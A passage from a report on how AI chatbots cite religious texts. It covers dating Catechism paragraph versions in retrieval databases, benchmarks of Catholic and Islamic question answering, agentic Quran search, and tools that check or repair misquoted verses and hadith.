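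Always preferring the newest text causes a different error. Shadle (2024), in *Another Conversation with Magisterium AI*, recalls asking the chatbot in 2023 what historical figures such as Aquinas thought about issues like religious liberty. It answered with current church teaching instead. Someone who asks what the Catechism said in 2005 about executions would have the same problem if the system could only return the 2018 text.

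The database therefore needs to store a start date and an end date for every version of a paragraph. If version $v$ came into force on date $s_v$ and its replacement on date $e_v$, then for a question about date $t$ the system should return the version for which

$$s_v \leq t < e_v$$

The current version has no end date. The software would set $t$ to today unless the question is about another time. For paragraph 2267, it would return the 2018 text for a question about current teaching and the 1997 text for a question about 2005. The answer should show the version's date so that a reader with an older printed copy can see why the wording differs.

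The software filters out the old paragraph before the model sees any passages, so the model can't copy it from the search results, although it might still recall it from training. An instruction to ignore the old Catechism could fail, as a similar instruction did when Ang told Magisterium AI to explain blessings without using *Fiducia Supplicans*. It cited the document anyway, in both its standard and reasoning modes.

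Deleting old editions would be simpler, but it would not remove the old wording. John Paul II's encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995) quotes the 1992 version of paragraph 2267, and any serious Catholic database will include that encyclical, along with many books and articles written before 2018 that quote one of the earlier versions. A search for "Catechism death penalty" could easily return one of these. The encyclical itself is not out of date, so the system would have to recognise the quotation inside it and add a note that the paragraph has since changed. This is much more work than dating the Catechism, particularly with more than 32,000 documents.

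Dates also can't settle which of two documents carries more weight. Ang proposes two further criteria, authority and form. By authority he means that Aquinas may deserve more weight than a later but lesser theologian. By form he means that an old text may express a lasting truth in language that would now mislead or offend, as the "state of subjection" line did. Software can apply the rule about dates once someone has entered them, but authority and form require theological judgement, so they are harder to automate, and Catholics will disagree about the results.

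The problem is harder for general assistants that answer from memory, because they were probably trained on both the 1997 and the 2018 wording and have no dated record to check. Adding "as revised in 2018" to the question should help, but only a user who already knows about the revision would think of it.

### The missing error rate

There seems to be no published figure for how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini invents a catechism reference or gives the wrong paragraph number. The closest tests do not measure this. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which examines whether AI advice respects the user's professed faith, has 76 Catholic scenarios. Each is tied to paragraphs of the Catechism, which guide the judge who marks the advice. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) tests theological and pastoral guidance. For Catholic questions, it penalizes models that present defined dogma as private opinion.

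The Catholic Faithfulness Index has a similar limitation and a conflict of interest. TrueCatholic, which makes a chatbot that competes with Magisterium AI, published the index in February 2026 as *How faithful is your AI to Catholic teaching?* An AI judge scored answers to 50 questions from 1 to 5 and took off points for neutrality. For example, the answer "Catholics believe the Eucharist is really the Body of Christ, but other Christians disagree" loses points even though it is true.

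| System | Score before penalties | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| TrueCatholic AI | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.69 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o | 3.67 | 2.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.60 | 2.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.64 | 2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.98 | 1.62 |

TrueCatholic discloses that it made both the test and the winning product. Its chatbot is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2,700 lines of doctrinal instructions, which the other models didn't have, so its 2.44-point lead over plain Sonnet comes from those instructions. This is good evidence that instructions can make a model answer the way TrueCatholic wants, but the index doesn't score quotations or references separately. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also well behind the leading models by then.

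The penalties are hard to reproduce from the published description. TrueCatholic lists the largest penalty as 0.60 points and counts 22 violations for Gemini. Even if all 22 received the largest penalty, they would lower Gemini's average over 50 questions by only 0.26 points, but its score fell by 0.69. The penalties may be percentages, or the final score may use weights that the page doesn't explain. The order of the general models depends on how the penalties are calculated, because four of these models were within a tenth of a point of each other before the penalties.

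Magisterium AI is missing from the index, although *Unapologetically Catholic*, TrueCatholic's page for its own chatbot, advertises the index as a test of "every Catholic AI". TrueCatholic says it tested only models available through standard programming interfaces and plans to add other Catholic products later. Magisterium AI did have a programming interface in April 2025, when Ang counted 63 users of it, but it may not have worked with TrueCatholic's software.

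A proper test of catechism citations would take fairly little work. A tester could ask the model for the text of randomly chosen paragraphs, then separately give it a teaching and ask for the paragraph number. The second task needs careful marking because every number from 1 to 2,865 exists, so checking that a paragraph is real would catch very few mistakes. The Catechism also groups its paragraphs by subject, so a wrong number may lead to something that looks relevant. For example, a model might wrongly cite paragraph 2268, which condemns murder, for the teaching on the death penalty.

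Some teachings also appear under more than one paragraph number, because most parts of the Catechism end with short "In Brief" paragraphs that repeat the main points. A tester who accepted only one number for each teaching would mark some correct citations as wrong. The tester would need a list of acceptable paragraphs for each teaching, as well as the date of the edition.

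## Giving models a Quran to search: the IslamicFaithQA experiment

There seems to be no published test of Magisterium AI with its document search switched off, so outsiders can't tell how much the search improves its answers. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, January 2026) makes this kind of comparison for Islamic questions. It compares models working from memory, models given a few verses before answering, and models that could search the Quran themselves. The models were more accurate when given verses, and more accurate still when they could search. But the test measures whether answers are right, so it can miss a misquoted verse in a right answer.

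### The questions and the judge

IslamicFaithQA, the benchmark used in the experiment, has 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. The researchers collected them from earlier test sets, several of them multiple-choice. Where a set had difficulty ratings, they kept only the hardest questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rewrote the questions as open ones with one short answer each. This stops a model from scoring by guessing among four options and lets it decline to answer.

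GPT-4.1 also marks the answers. It compares the meaning of each one with the reference answer, ignoring differences in wording and punctuation, and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers, so declining a question lowers a model's score as much as getting it wrong.

On a sample of 200 items, GPT-4.1 agreed with human graders 79% of the time. Some questions are hard to mark. One asks for the main objective of training oneself to love doing good, and the reference answer is true happiness. AceGPT-v2-8B, an Arabic-focused model, replied that the aim is to build a habit of good deeds, improve one's character, earn rewards and benefit society. GPT-4.1 marked this incorrect, which seems harsh.

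Requiring a single answer is also awkward for Islamic law, because the legal schools disagree. The instructions for rewriting the questions include a sample about whether a Muslim must repeat the ritual washing before prayer after eating camel meat. The sample answer is yes, with a citation to a hadith in Sahih Muslim. The Hanbali school agrees, but the other three Sunni schools generally don't require the washing. A model that gave the majority view would be marked wrong. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their format under-represents questions with several valid answers.

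### Three ways to answer a question about dawn

In the simplest condition, the model gets the question and answers from memory.

For the second condition, the researchers split the Quran into 6,236 records, one per verse. A program called mE5-base compares each question with every verse by meaning, and the model receives the five closest matches. This search happens only once, before the model starts writing, so the model cannot request other verses.

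In the agentic condition, the model has four functions that it can call:

- search the whole Quran by meaning
- search by meaning within one chapter
- read a particular verse, given its chapter and number
- look up basic information about a chapter

Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, made an average of six calls per question. Its answers used about three times as many tokens as with a single search and took 3.45 seconds instead of 0.52. Most people would wait three more seconds for a better answer, but the extra computing costs might matter to a free service with many users.

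One question is when the time for Fajr, the dawn prayer, begins. The reference answer is "true dawn", the first light that spreads along the horizon. With a single search, Qwen3-4B answered that Fajr begins at dawn, "i.e., sunrise time when daylight starts to appear". The time for Fajr ends at sunrise, usually more than an hour after true dawn, so anyone who followed this answer would pray too late. With the four functions, the same model answered that Fajr begins at true dawn, when the dawn becomes distinct from the night, and cited Quran 2:187.

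GPT-4.1 rightly marked the second answer correct, but IslamicFaithQA doesn't require the judge to decide whether the citation supports the answer. The cited verse, Quran 2:187, is about fasting and lets Muslims eat and drink until they can tell the white thread of dawn from the black thread. It doesn't mention the dawn prayer, though jurists hold that the fast and the time for that prayer begin at the same moment. A strict marker could therefore call the citation misgrounded, while a generous one would accept the verse as evidence of what "dawn" means.

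### How much of the gain came from retrieval

Bhatia and colleagues summarise the Qwen result as a rise from 21.85% to 38.85% with a single search and 48.90% with agentic retrieval. This overstates the effect of the single search, because part of the gain came from extra training. Before giving Qwen any verses, the researchers trained it on 25,000 Islamic questions with reasoned answers, then used another 5,000 examples to reward good answers. This training alone raised its score to 30.83%, so the single search added about 8 percentage points.

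| Percentage correct | From memory | After extra training | With one search | With agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 21.85 | 30.83 | 38.85 | 48.90 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 35.40 | 38.18 | 41.20 | Not reported |
| ALLaM-7B | 37.75 | 39.55 | 40.76 | Not reported |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.65 | Not trained | 51.50 | 57.30 |

Qwen gained 27 points in total, about 9 from training, 8 from the single search and 10 from letting the model search for itself (agentic retrieval). Fanar-2-27B is a cleaner test of retrieval because it had no extra training. The single search added 2.85 points to its score and agentic retrieval added another 5.80, giving it the best score in the experiment.

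Small gains in this table may not mean much. The paper reports two scores for Fanar-2-27B answering the Arabic questions from memory, 48.20% in one section and 50.40% in another. The model chose its words partly at random, so a repeated run would give somewhat different answers. A single search raised Fanar's Arabic score by 2.10 points, slightly less than the 2.20-point difference between those two runs. ALLaM's gain of 1.21 points is also too small to rely on. Qwen's gains are much larger, and so is Fanar's improvement in English, from 50.50% with one search to 60.20% with agentic retrieval.

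Agentic retrieval helped Qwen more in Arabic and Fanar more in English. Compared with a single search, Qwen gained 14.4 points in Arabic and 5.7 in English, while Fanar gained 1.9 in Arabic and 9.7 in English. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that reading the verses reduces the gap between languages, because the model works from the same text whichever language the question is in. The gap did shrink for Qwen, from 12.1 points to 1.4, but Fanar went from 3.5 points better in Arabic to 5.8 points better in English. The researchers write that they also ran agentic retrieval on ALLaM and Fanar-1-9B, but their results table doesn't include those scores.

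The reason agentic retrieval helped is also unclear. The researchers examined 36 questions that Qwen got right with agentic retrieval but not with a single search. It had previously answered 12 wrongly and left 24 unanswered. These 36 must come from a smaller sample, since a gain of ten points across 3,810 questions would be about 380 extra correct answers. The analysis also leaves out questions that a model answered correctly before searching and wrongly afterward.

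### Arabic models and searchable text

Specialising in Arabic raised scores by up to 18 points when models answered from memory. ALLaM-7B scored 37.75% and Fanar-1-9B scored 35.40%, while Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, scored 19.40%.

Not every Arabic model had this advantage. The Arabic-focused models AceGPT-v2-8B and SILMA-9B scored 25.95% and 24.45%, close to the 25.70% scored by EuroLLM-9B, whose developers concentrated on European languages. As with the IslamicEval results, ALLaM and Fanar may have done better because they were trained on more Islamic text, but the scores aren't enough to confirm this.

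Retrieval closed much of the gap between Qwen3-4B and Fanar-2-27B. Without retrieval, Fanar scored 26.8 points higher than the original Qwen. The gap was 17.8 points after Qwen's extra training, and 8.4 points when both models had agentic retrieval. Qwen with agentic retrieval slightly outscored Fanar without retrieval, although Fanar is nearly seven times larger.

Qwen's extra training had made it a specialised model too, so this isn't quite a case of a general model catching up with a specialised one. To separate the effect of the training from that of the search functions, the researchers would have had to give the original Qwen the search functions as well. It might have gained more than the trained version, since it had more to learn from the verses, or less, if the training had taught the trained version how to use them.

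### Wrong answers and missing answers

The researchers also report how often each model answered wrongly or not at all when working from memory. The figures below average the Arabic and English results, and the last column counts only the questions that the model attempted.

| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Not attempted (%) | Correct when attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.05 | 25.85 | 26.10 | 65 |
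| ALLaM-7B | 37.75 | 58.30 | 3.95 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 21.85 | 45.25 | 32.90 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21.55 | 24.90 | 53.55 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.40 | 60.70 | 19.90 | 24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.00 | 8.35 | 76.65 | 64 |

ALLaM has the second-best score even though it is wrong more often than it is right. It almost never declines to answer. Qwen3-14B was about as accurate as Fanar-2-27B on the questions it answered, although it looks like one of the worst models in the experiment.

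Suppose that a wrong answer cost a point, as in the marking scheme discussed at the start of this report. If $c$ is the percentage correct and $w$ the percentage incorrect, the new score would be

$$s = c - w$$

Fanar-2-27B would still come first, with 22.2. Qwen3-14B would rise to second, with 6.7, and ALLaM would fall to −20.6. A model that declined every question would score zero, and 19 of the 22 models for which the researchers give these figures would score below zero. This ranking is probably more useful than the published one for someone who plans to act on the answers.

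However, a missing answer isn't always a sign of caution. Several of the models with the most missing answers write out long reasoning before they answer. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, left 90% of the Arabic questions unanswered. The researchers capped the length of every response, so some of these models may have reached the limit before they finished reasoning. Those responses would count as "not attempted" even if the model was about to give a confident wrong answer.

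The most important gap in the results is the lack of such figures for the conditions with retrieval. Qwen's score rose by ten points when it could search for itself, but it could also have given more wrong answers if having verses to cite led it to answer more questions. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of Gemma with and without retrieval, the error rate on verses fell but the number of wrong verses rose.

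### Questions the Quran doesn't answer

Inheritance law makes up 26.4% of the questions, and jurisprudence (prayer, fasting, contracts and similar matters) another 17.4%. The Quran addresses both, but many of the rules come from hadith and later legal scholarship. The paper's workflow description mentions a database of the Quran and hadith, but all four search functions cover only the Quran.

Inheritance shows what goes missing. Suppose a woman dies and leaves a husband and two full sisters, with no children or parents. Quran 4:12 gives the husband half of the estate, and 4:176 gives the sisters two-thirds. Together that is seven-sixths, more than the whole estate. Sunni jurists deal with this by reducing every share in proportion:

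$$\frac{1/2}{7/6} = \frac{3}{7} \qquad\qquad \frac{2/3}{7/6} = \frac{4}{7}$$

No verse contains this rule, so a model could find both verses and quote them perfectly but still be unable to work out the answer from them. It would need to know the rule from training. Many of the questions that models still got wrong with retrieval may be of this kind, but the researchers don't break down the retrieval results by subject.

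Data from a working chatbot gives some idea of what people would want in the index. *Ansari* (2026), a paper about the Islamic assistant of that name, describes tools for searching the Quran, hadith collections, an encyclopedia of Islamic law and commentaries on the Quran. Across 22,081 conversations, the assistant searched the Quran in 51.6%, hadith in 43.8% and the legal encyclopedia in 34.1%, with some conversations involving more than one of these. A Quran-only index would have lacked a source the assistant tried to search in a large share of these conversations.

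A system with wider sources did better on the same benchmark. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes this retrieval system, which appeared earlier in the hadith results of *IslamicMMLU*. The system sorts each question into one of nine types and sends it to a matching tool. Requests for a particular verse go to a lookup function that returns the standard text word for word, legal questions to a search of legal documents, and inheritance cases to a calculator that applies the proportional reduction.

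| System | Percentage correct on IslamicFaithQA |
|---|---|
| Fanar-Sadiq | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.4 |
| GPT-5 | 51.2 |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.2 |
| ALLaM-7B | 42.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.4 |

So the 57.30% from January is no longer the best result. The new scores are probably for Arabic questions only, because those for Fanar-2-27B and ALLaM are identical to the Arabic scores that Bhatia and colleagues published. In that case the fair comparison is with the 54.40% that Fanar-2-27B achieved in Arabic with agentic retrieval, and Fanar-Sadiq is 11 points ahead. (GPT-4.1, which wrote the questions and marks the answers, comes last in this table. It had the reference answers in front of it for both of those jobs.)

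Gemini 3 Pro also beat Fanar-2-27B in Arabic, even though Fanar could search the Quran and Gemini was apparently working from memory. The models in the January experiment had at most 27 billion parameters, and a much larger general model had memorised enough to make up for having no text to consult. Newer general models have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. It is unknown whether they would gain as much as Qwen did from a searchable Quran, but the stronger models in January gained less, which suggests that they would not.

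Adding tools also adds ways for the system to fail. Fanar-Sadiq sorted 90.1% of a set of 700 questions correctly, so about one question in ten could go to the wrong tool. On a separate multiple-choice test of inheritance law, it scored 72.2% despite its calculator, compared with 94.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Abbas and colleagues think the system often calculated the right shares and then picked the wrong option. That is plausible, and such an error would matter less to a user who asked an open question.

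### A right answer with an unchecked citation

None of these scores measures citation accuracy. The judge's rules only require an answer to contain the information the question asked for. If the question is about when Fajr begins, a model could say "true dawn", cite Quran 2:178 instead of 2:187, and probably get full marks. It could also misquote the verse, because the judge ignores wording. The judge might favour answers that include a reference, which would inflate the scores of models that had searched, but the researchers didn't test for this.

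Each record in the index includes the Arabic in a normalised spelling, which makes searching easier by removing variations in how people write the same word. Normalising usually removes the diacritics too. If the models were given only that version, they could copy it exactly and still not reproduce the text as it appears in a printed Quran.

Fanar-Sadiq checks quotations and puts its references into a standard form, but Abbas and colleagues don't report how often the finished references are right. They list better checking of hadith quotations as future work. In *Islamic Large Language Models*, a June 2026 survey of the field, Mouhoub recommends treating citation checking as a separate component and lists "citation validity" among the things to measure. He cites Fanar-Sadiq as an example of good design, but gives no figure for how often its references, or those of any other grounded Islamic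 system, are right.

Mouhoub also explains how retrieval can produce a bad citation even when the text is accurate. A model may find a verse about one situation and use it to justify a ruling about another, without giving the legal argument that connects them. The Fajr answer is a mild case because the connection between fasting and prayer times is uncontroversial, but in other cases scholars may disagree about the missing argument.

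### Finding the verse and copying it

A citation produced by retrieval requires the software to find the right verse and the model to reproduce it. In other tests, which cover these steps separately, finding the verse is much harder than reproducing it.

*Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge*, a workshop paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, uses 881 questions based on 200 verses. In one task, Fanar-1-9B had to identify the verse behind a question and was right 15.6% of the time. A search program that compares meanings, the same general type Bhatia and colleagues used, had the right verse among its first five results 45.1% of the time.

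The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the search program had five chances and Fanar had one. But the paper also gives the program's mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right verse. It was 0.341. If the calculation ignored everything below fifth place, this is enough to estimate how often the right verse came first. Call that share $p$. The remaining $0.451 - p$ lie somewhere between second and fifth place, so

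$$p + \frac{0.451-p}{5} \;\leq\; 0.341 \;\leq\; p + \frac{0.451-p}{2}$$

This puts $p$ between 23% and 31%. The search program would therefore beat Fanar even with only one chance, though by much less than 45.1 to 15.6. (If the calculation included lower positions, $p$ could be smaller.)

Even with five chances, the program missed the right verse more than half the time. It did best on simple recall questions, at 73%, and on verses whose wording language models can easily predict, at 57%. Questions that ask for judgement are harder to match because they share fewer words and ideas with the verse behind them. Bhatia and colleagues found that their own search program was also weak. On questions from IslamicEval 2025, it scored 0.138, where 1 means all the relevant passages come first. An older word-matching method scored 0.094.

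This probably explains much of the pattern in the January results. A single search often gives the model five verses that don't contain the answer, so it helps only a little. A model that can read those verses and search again has more chances to find the right one. The final answer still depends on the model recognising the right verse.

Copying verses is easier, at least with the right tool. Alghifari and colleagues at the International Islamic University Malaysia, whose results appeared earlier, gave small models access to a database through SQL, a standard language for database queries. To quote the Throne Verse, for example, the model writes a query for chapter 2, verse 255, and the database returns the stored text without comparing meanings. The public abstract doesn't name the models, so it isn't clear whether the ones that scored under 1% from memory also scored over 95% with the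 database. Commercial Quran connectors give general assistants a similar lookup.

The remaining errors, up to 5%, could come from a badly written query or from the model miscopying the verse. A developer could prevent copying errors by having the software insert the verse directly into the answer, as Fanar-Sadiq does when someone asks for a particular verse. But an exact lookup requires a chapter and verse number, and most people who ask a chatbot about divorce or prayer don't supply one. The number then has to come from the model's memory or from a search by meaning. If the number is wrong, the database will return an accurate copy of the wrong verse.

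## Checking quotations after the answer is written

Looking up scripture before answering doesn't remove every error. The Gemma system with retrieval in IslamicEval 2025 still got 18% of its verses wrong. A developer can add a second safeguard, software that compares the finished answer with the canonical text before anyone reads it. IslamicEval entrants built checkers that were good at finding quotations and fairly good at judging whether they were accurate, but corrected very few of the wrong ones.

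### Find, judge, repair

Mubarak and colleagues split the check into three tasks, using the chatbot answers that their experts had marked:

1. Find where each quoted verse or hadith starts and ends, even if its wording is wrong.
2. Decide whether the quotation matches the canonical text.
3. Replace a wrong quotation with the complete correct text, or report that no original exists.

The finding task used F1, which combines the percentage of highlighted text that was quotation with the percentage of quoted text that the software highlighted. The other two tasks used accuracy. The organisers also calculated what an entrant would score by giving the same answer every time.

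| Task | Best score | Lazy answer | Score for the lazy answer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 90.06% | "There are no quotations" | 36.17% | 84% |
| Judge | 89.82% | "Every quotation is correct" | 70.00% | 66% |
| Repair | 68.18% | "No original exists" | 67.52% | 2% |

The last column is a calculation from the published scores. It shows how far the best entry got from the lazy score towards 100%.

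Each task had its own batch of 104 test answers, and nobody measured performance on all the tasks run in sequence. A checker can't judge a quotation that it failed to find, so a complete system would probably do worse than these separate scores suggest.

The best entry for finding quotations, described in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task* (Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues, 2025), used o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Language models are bad at counting characters, so o4-mini wrote short Python programs to find where each quotation began and ended. The team also tried o3 and three sizes of GPT-5, but none of these produced any of its top three results.

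Specialising in Arabic did not help with this task. Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues (2025) report in *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* that GPT-4o scored 87.2% and ALLaM-34B, a larger relative of the model that quoted verses well, scored 78.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to ALLaM, which had to write the character positions of the quotations itself, whereas GPT-4o only had to put markers around them.

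### One altered verse

To judge and repair quotations, Al Adel and colleagues ran a series of searches, from strict to loose, and stopped at the first confident match. To see what each kind of search contributes, suppose a chatbot quotes Quran 94:6 as *inna ba'da al-'usri yusra*, "surely *after* hardship comes ease". The verse reads *inna ma'a al-'usri yusra*, "surely *with* hardship comes ease".

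**Exact matching** fails because no verse has this wording. It would also fail if the chatbot quoted the right words but left out a vowel mark.

**Normalised matching** removes diacritics and punctuation from both texts before comparing them, so quotations that differ only in those marks now match. The altered verse still does not match, because *ba'da* and *ma'a* have different letters.

**Fuzzy matching** looks for verses that share many short strings of letters with the quotation. The altered verse contains 15 overlapping three-character strings, counting spaces, and ten of them occur in both 94:5 and 94:6. Those two verses are identical except that 94:5 has a one-letter prefix meaning "so". The altered verse is two single-letter changes from 94:6 and three from 94:5, so 94:6 is the closer match.

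**Semantic matching** compares meanings. The search would normally stop before this stage, but if it continued, it might also return 65:7, where God promises to bring ease after hardship. The chatbot's "after" may have come from that verse.

The software can therefore detect with certainty that the quotation is wrong, but it identifies the replacement verse less reliably. The contest required an exact match, so if the expert had chosen 94:5 as the intended verse, a system that supplied 94:6 would get no credit.

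Semantic matching, which searches by meaning, matters more when the chatbot's wording is further from the text. The Arabic for "Relief follows distress" shares few letters with any of these verses, so a fuzzy search might miss them. Semantic matching could find them, but it couldn't show whether the chatbot had misquoted the Quran or was repeating a proverb.

Loose matching has a cost when the task is only to judge the quotation. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, accepted a verse if its similarity to the real text was at least 0.9. The measure depends on the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Without diacritics, 94:6 has 16 characters, the altered verse has 17, and the longest shared sequence has 15. Under one common definition of similarity, this gives

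$$\frac{2 \times 15}{16 + 17} \approx 0.91$$

The altered verse would pass as correct, though it would fail if 15 were divided by the length of the longer text, which gives 0.88. A long verse with one wrong word would pass under either definition. HUMAIN's software also removed diacritics before comparing, so it could not have caught the wrong vowel that changes the meaning of Quran 9:3.

Omayrah and colleagues were lenient because the Quran circulates in several legitimate spellings. On their development set (the practice data), strict matching rejected 15% of the correct verses, and 5% of the verses it approved were wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 cut the wrong rejections to 3% but raised the share of approved verses that were wrong to 14%. Someone preparing a sermon would probably prefer strict matching, since an unnecessary check takes a minute and preaching a false verse is much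 worse.

### Why repair barely beat "no original exists"

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 308 wrong quotations, 208 with no original and 100 with one. HUMAIN's system, the better of the two entered for this task, got 210 right, two more than it would have got by answering "no original" every time.

Suppose a system correctly repairs $r$ of the 100 real passages but wrongly supplies a verse or hadith for $f$ of the 208 inventions. Its total is

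$$208 + r - f$$

A system that repairs quotations beats one that makes no repairs only if it makes more good repairs than false ones. HUMAIN's margin was two, which could mean 50 good repairs and 48 false ones, or 20 and 18. Omayrah and colleagues don't report how many of each it made.

False repairs are hard to avoid because an invented verse usually sounds like the Quran. It may share one or two common words with a real verse, and a search will nearly always return something. In other cases, the chatbot's text and the right verse tell the same story in quite different words, so a system that requires a close match misses a repair it should have made. Raising the match threshold reduces false repairs but increases missed ones.

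The scoring also gives these errors equal weight, although a reader might not. When a system wrongly reports "no original", the reader loses a real verse. Replacing an invented quotation with an unrelated verse leaves the reader with an accurately worded quotation that doesn't support the argument, and no later check of the wording would catch the error.

More powerful models did not solve the problem. Al Adel and colleagues gave GPT-5 the source texts as files and let it search them. It scored 61.04%, about 20 quotations fewer than the lazy answer. Their cheaper series of searches scored 66.56%. HUMAIN's final method scored 72.74% on the development set but only 68.18% on the test set, which suggests the team had tuned it too closely to a small sample.

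In the repair task, both teams did better on hadiths than on verses, although Mubarak and colleagues write that systems did consistently better on verses. HUMAIN scored 75.74% on hadiths and 62.21% on verses. A likely explanation is that more of the false hadiths had no original, so "no original" was the right answer more often.

The organisers conclude that developers should prevent errors while the model is writing, for example through retrieval, instead of correcting them afterwards. This is persuasive for invented quotations, because there is no correct text to restore. But the contest didn't compare the two approaches, and a system with retrieval still needs a check. A checker can also delete a wrong quotation or put a warning next to it instead of repairing it. That requires only the first two tasks, where the entrants did much better.

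### Letting the checker abstain

The contest required an answer for every quotation, but Rushdi and colleagues added the option of abstaining when model outputs disagreed too much. They collected seven outputs for each quotation, some already public and some from their own runs on different families of models.

A simple measure of disagreement is the share of outputs outside the largest group. If five of seven outputs restore the altered verse as 94:6, one restores it as 94:5 and one reports no original, the disagreement is 2/7, or 29%. A strict setting might withhold that answer, while a looser one would accept 94:6.

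On the development set for the repair task, the method reached 94% accuracy on the quotations it answered while withholding 44%. For 100 wrong quotations, that works out as follows:

| | Best contest system | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 53 |
| Wrong | 32 | 3 |
| Withheld | 0 | 44 |

The system with abstention gets fewer answers right in total, but it makes about a tenth as many errors. Out of 100 quotations, an editor would have to look up 44 by hand and could mostly trust the other 56. An app that has to reply at once could leave the 44 out. Withholding only 14% was enough to pass the contest's reference score, but roughly 27 of the remaining 86 answers would still be wrong.

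The two columns come from different data. Rushdi and colleagues used the development set because the test labels were unavailable, and they present the contest scores as reference lines, not as a direct comparison. HUMAIN's score fell by more than four points between the two sets, which is a reason to compare the columns cautiously.

To avoid choosing a threshold that looked good only by chance, they set it on a calibration sample, using a formula that gives a cautious upper limit for the true error rate. They made the limit stricter to allow for having tried several thresholds. This caution is necessary with small samples. If a system makes 3 errors in 56 answers, its observed error rate is about 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 13% at the usual 95% confidence level.

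The public abstract does not include a count of how many confident answers were repairs. If invented quotations were as common in the development set as in the test set, a system could answer 56 of every 100 correctly by reporting "no original" each time, without restoring any verses.

Agreement can also be misleading. Models from different companies were trained on many of the same websites, so a misquotation that is popular online could get seven votes out of seven.

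### quran-validator

The contest entrants had to find quotations in answers that somebody else's chatbot had already written. A developer who controls the chatbot can make this much easier by telling the model to label its quotations. The open-source program quran-validator, by Yazin Alirhayim, works this way. Packagist's *quran-validator* page documents a version for the PHP programming language:

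1. The developer adds a standard instruction that tells the model to put each Quran quotation inside a tag with its chapter and verse number.
2. Ordinary code extracts the tagged text and compares it with a stored copy of all 6,236 verses, first exactly and then in normalised form.
3. If the quotation matches only after normalisation, the code can replace it with the standard text.
4. If it doesn't match at all, the code reports it as invalid, and the developer decides what to do.

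The third step handles the vowel error in Quran 9:3 better than HUMAIN's method did. Once the code removes the diacritics, the letters match, so the code replaces the whole quotation with the correctly marked verse. This step would not automatically repair "after hardship", because that quotation has a different word, but if the model had tagged it as 94:6, the code could show the developer the expected text and where the quotation differs from it.

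The program can also look for words that never occur in the Quran. This would expose some invented quotations, but not the altered verse, since all four of its words appear somewhere in the Quran.

Ordinary code does the comparing, so the result doesn't depend on a model's memory or willingness to approve. Using another model as the checker is riskier, because many of the open-weight models in the image test by Abtahi and colleagues tended to approve.

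Pkg Stats' *quran-validator* page, which covers the original JavaScript version, advertises "100% accuracy" in its tagline and "high accuracy" in its documentation. The 100% claim is plausible for comparing a tagged quotation with a stored verse, but it can't hold for a whole answer because the model may omit the tag. If it does, the code looks for Arabic text after phrases such as "Allah says", and it can also scan for untagged text that matches a complete verse. Both checks could miss a misquoted half-verse with no introductory phrase.

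PyPI's *Ijaza* page describes a Python version of the program, which other developers built for a project that transcribes and translates sermons live. It finds Quran passages in the transcript so that later steps keep them word for word. It also checks whether a language model has damaged a verse while tidying up the transcript.

### Paraphrases and hadith

An untagged paraphrase is harder to check because it has no clear boundaries and no single correct wording. "The Quran promises ease along with hardship" is a fair summary of 94:6, so a checker shouldn't reject it for not matching the verse word for word. "God says that after hardship comes ease" could be a summary or a misquotation, depending on whether the reader takes it as God's actual words. Translations also have no single correct wording, and quran-validator can't check an English quotation because its stored verses are in Arabic.

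Short Quranic phrases are also part of everyday Arabic, so someone who writes "praise be to God" is usually not citing the first chapter. *Context-Aware Extraction of Quranic References* proposes using a language model to identify from context which expressions the writer probably meant as references, and then fixed text patterns to verify their exact wording.

Hadiths are harder to check because people legitimately quote them in part and the collections contain many versions of the same report. HUMAIN's software approved a hadith only if the quotation, after normalisation, matched text in a database report letter for letter. On the development set, 97% of the hadiths it approved were correct, but it rejected 24% of genuine ones. With the setting chosen for verses, it rejected 7% of genuine verses.

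The rule also conflicted with the experts' marking, because a chatbot that perfectly quoted only the first half of a report would pass HUMAIN's check but fail the experts'. HUMAIN's rule seems more sensible for most readers, provided that the missing half doesn't change the meaning.

### Spotting an error and knowing the answer

An answer can also give a false reference without quoting any text. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its collection of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers, released in August. The question asks which chapter of the Quran has two places where the reader should prostrate. Fanar-1-9B's answer was "Surat al-Hajj, verses 18 and 29". The chapter is right, but the second verse should be 77. A program like quran-validator would miss this error because it would have no wording to compare.

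For each wrong answer, experts marked the exact characters that were false (here, just the "29") and wrote an explanation. Of the 1,000 answers about Islam, 497 contained at least one error. Of the errors marked in these answers, 61% involved the evidence, such as a mismatched citation, a wrong source or an unsupported claim. In the science answers, 93% of the errors were factual contradictions. All the answers came from one fairly small model, so the error rate is a poor guide to current leading assistants, but the contrast between the subjects supports checking references separately from the main answer.

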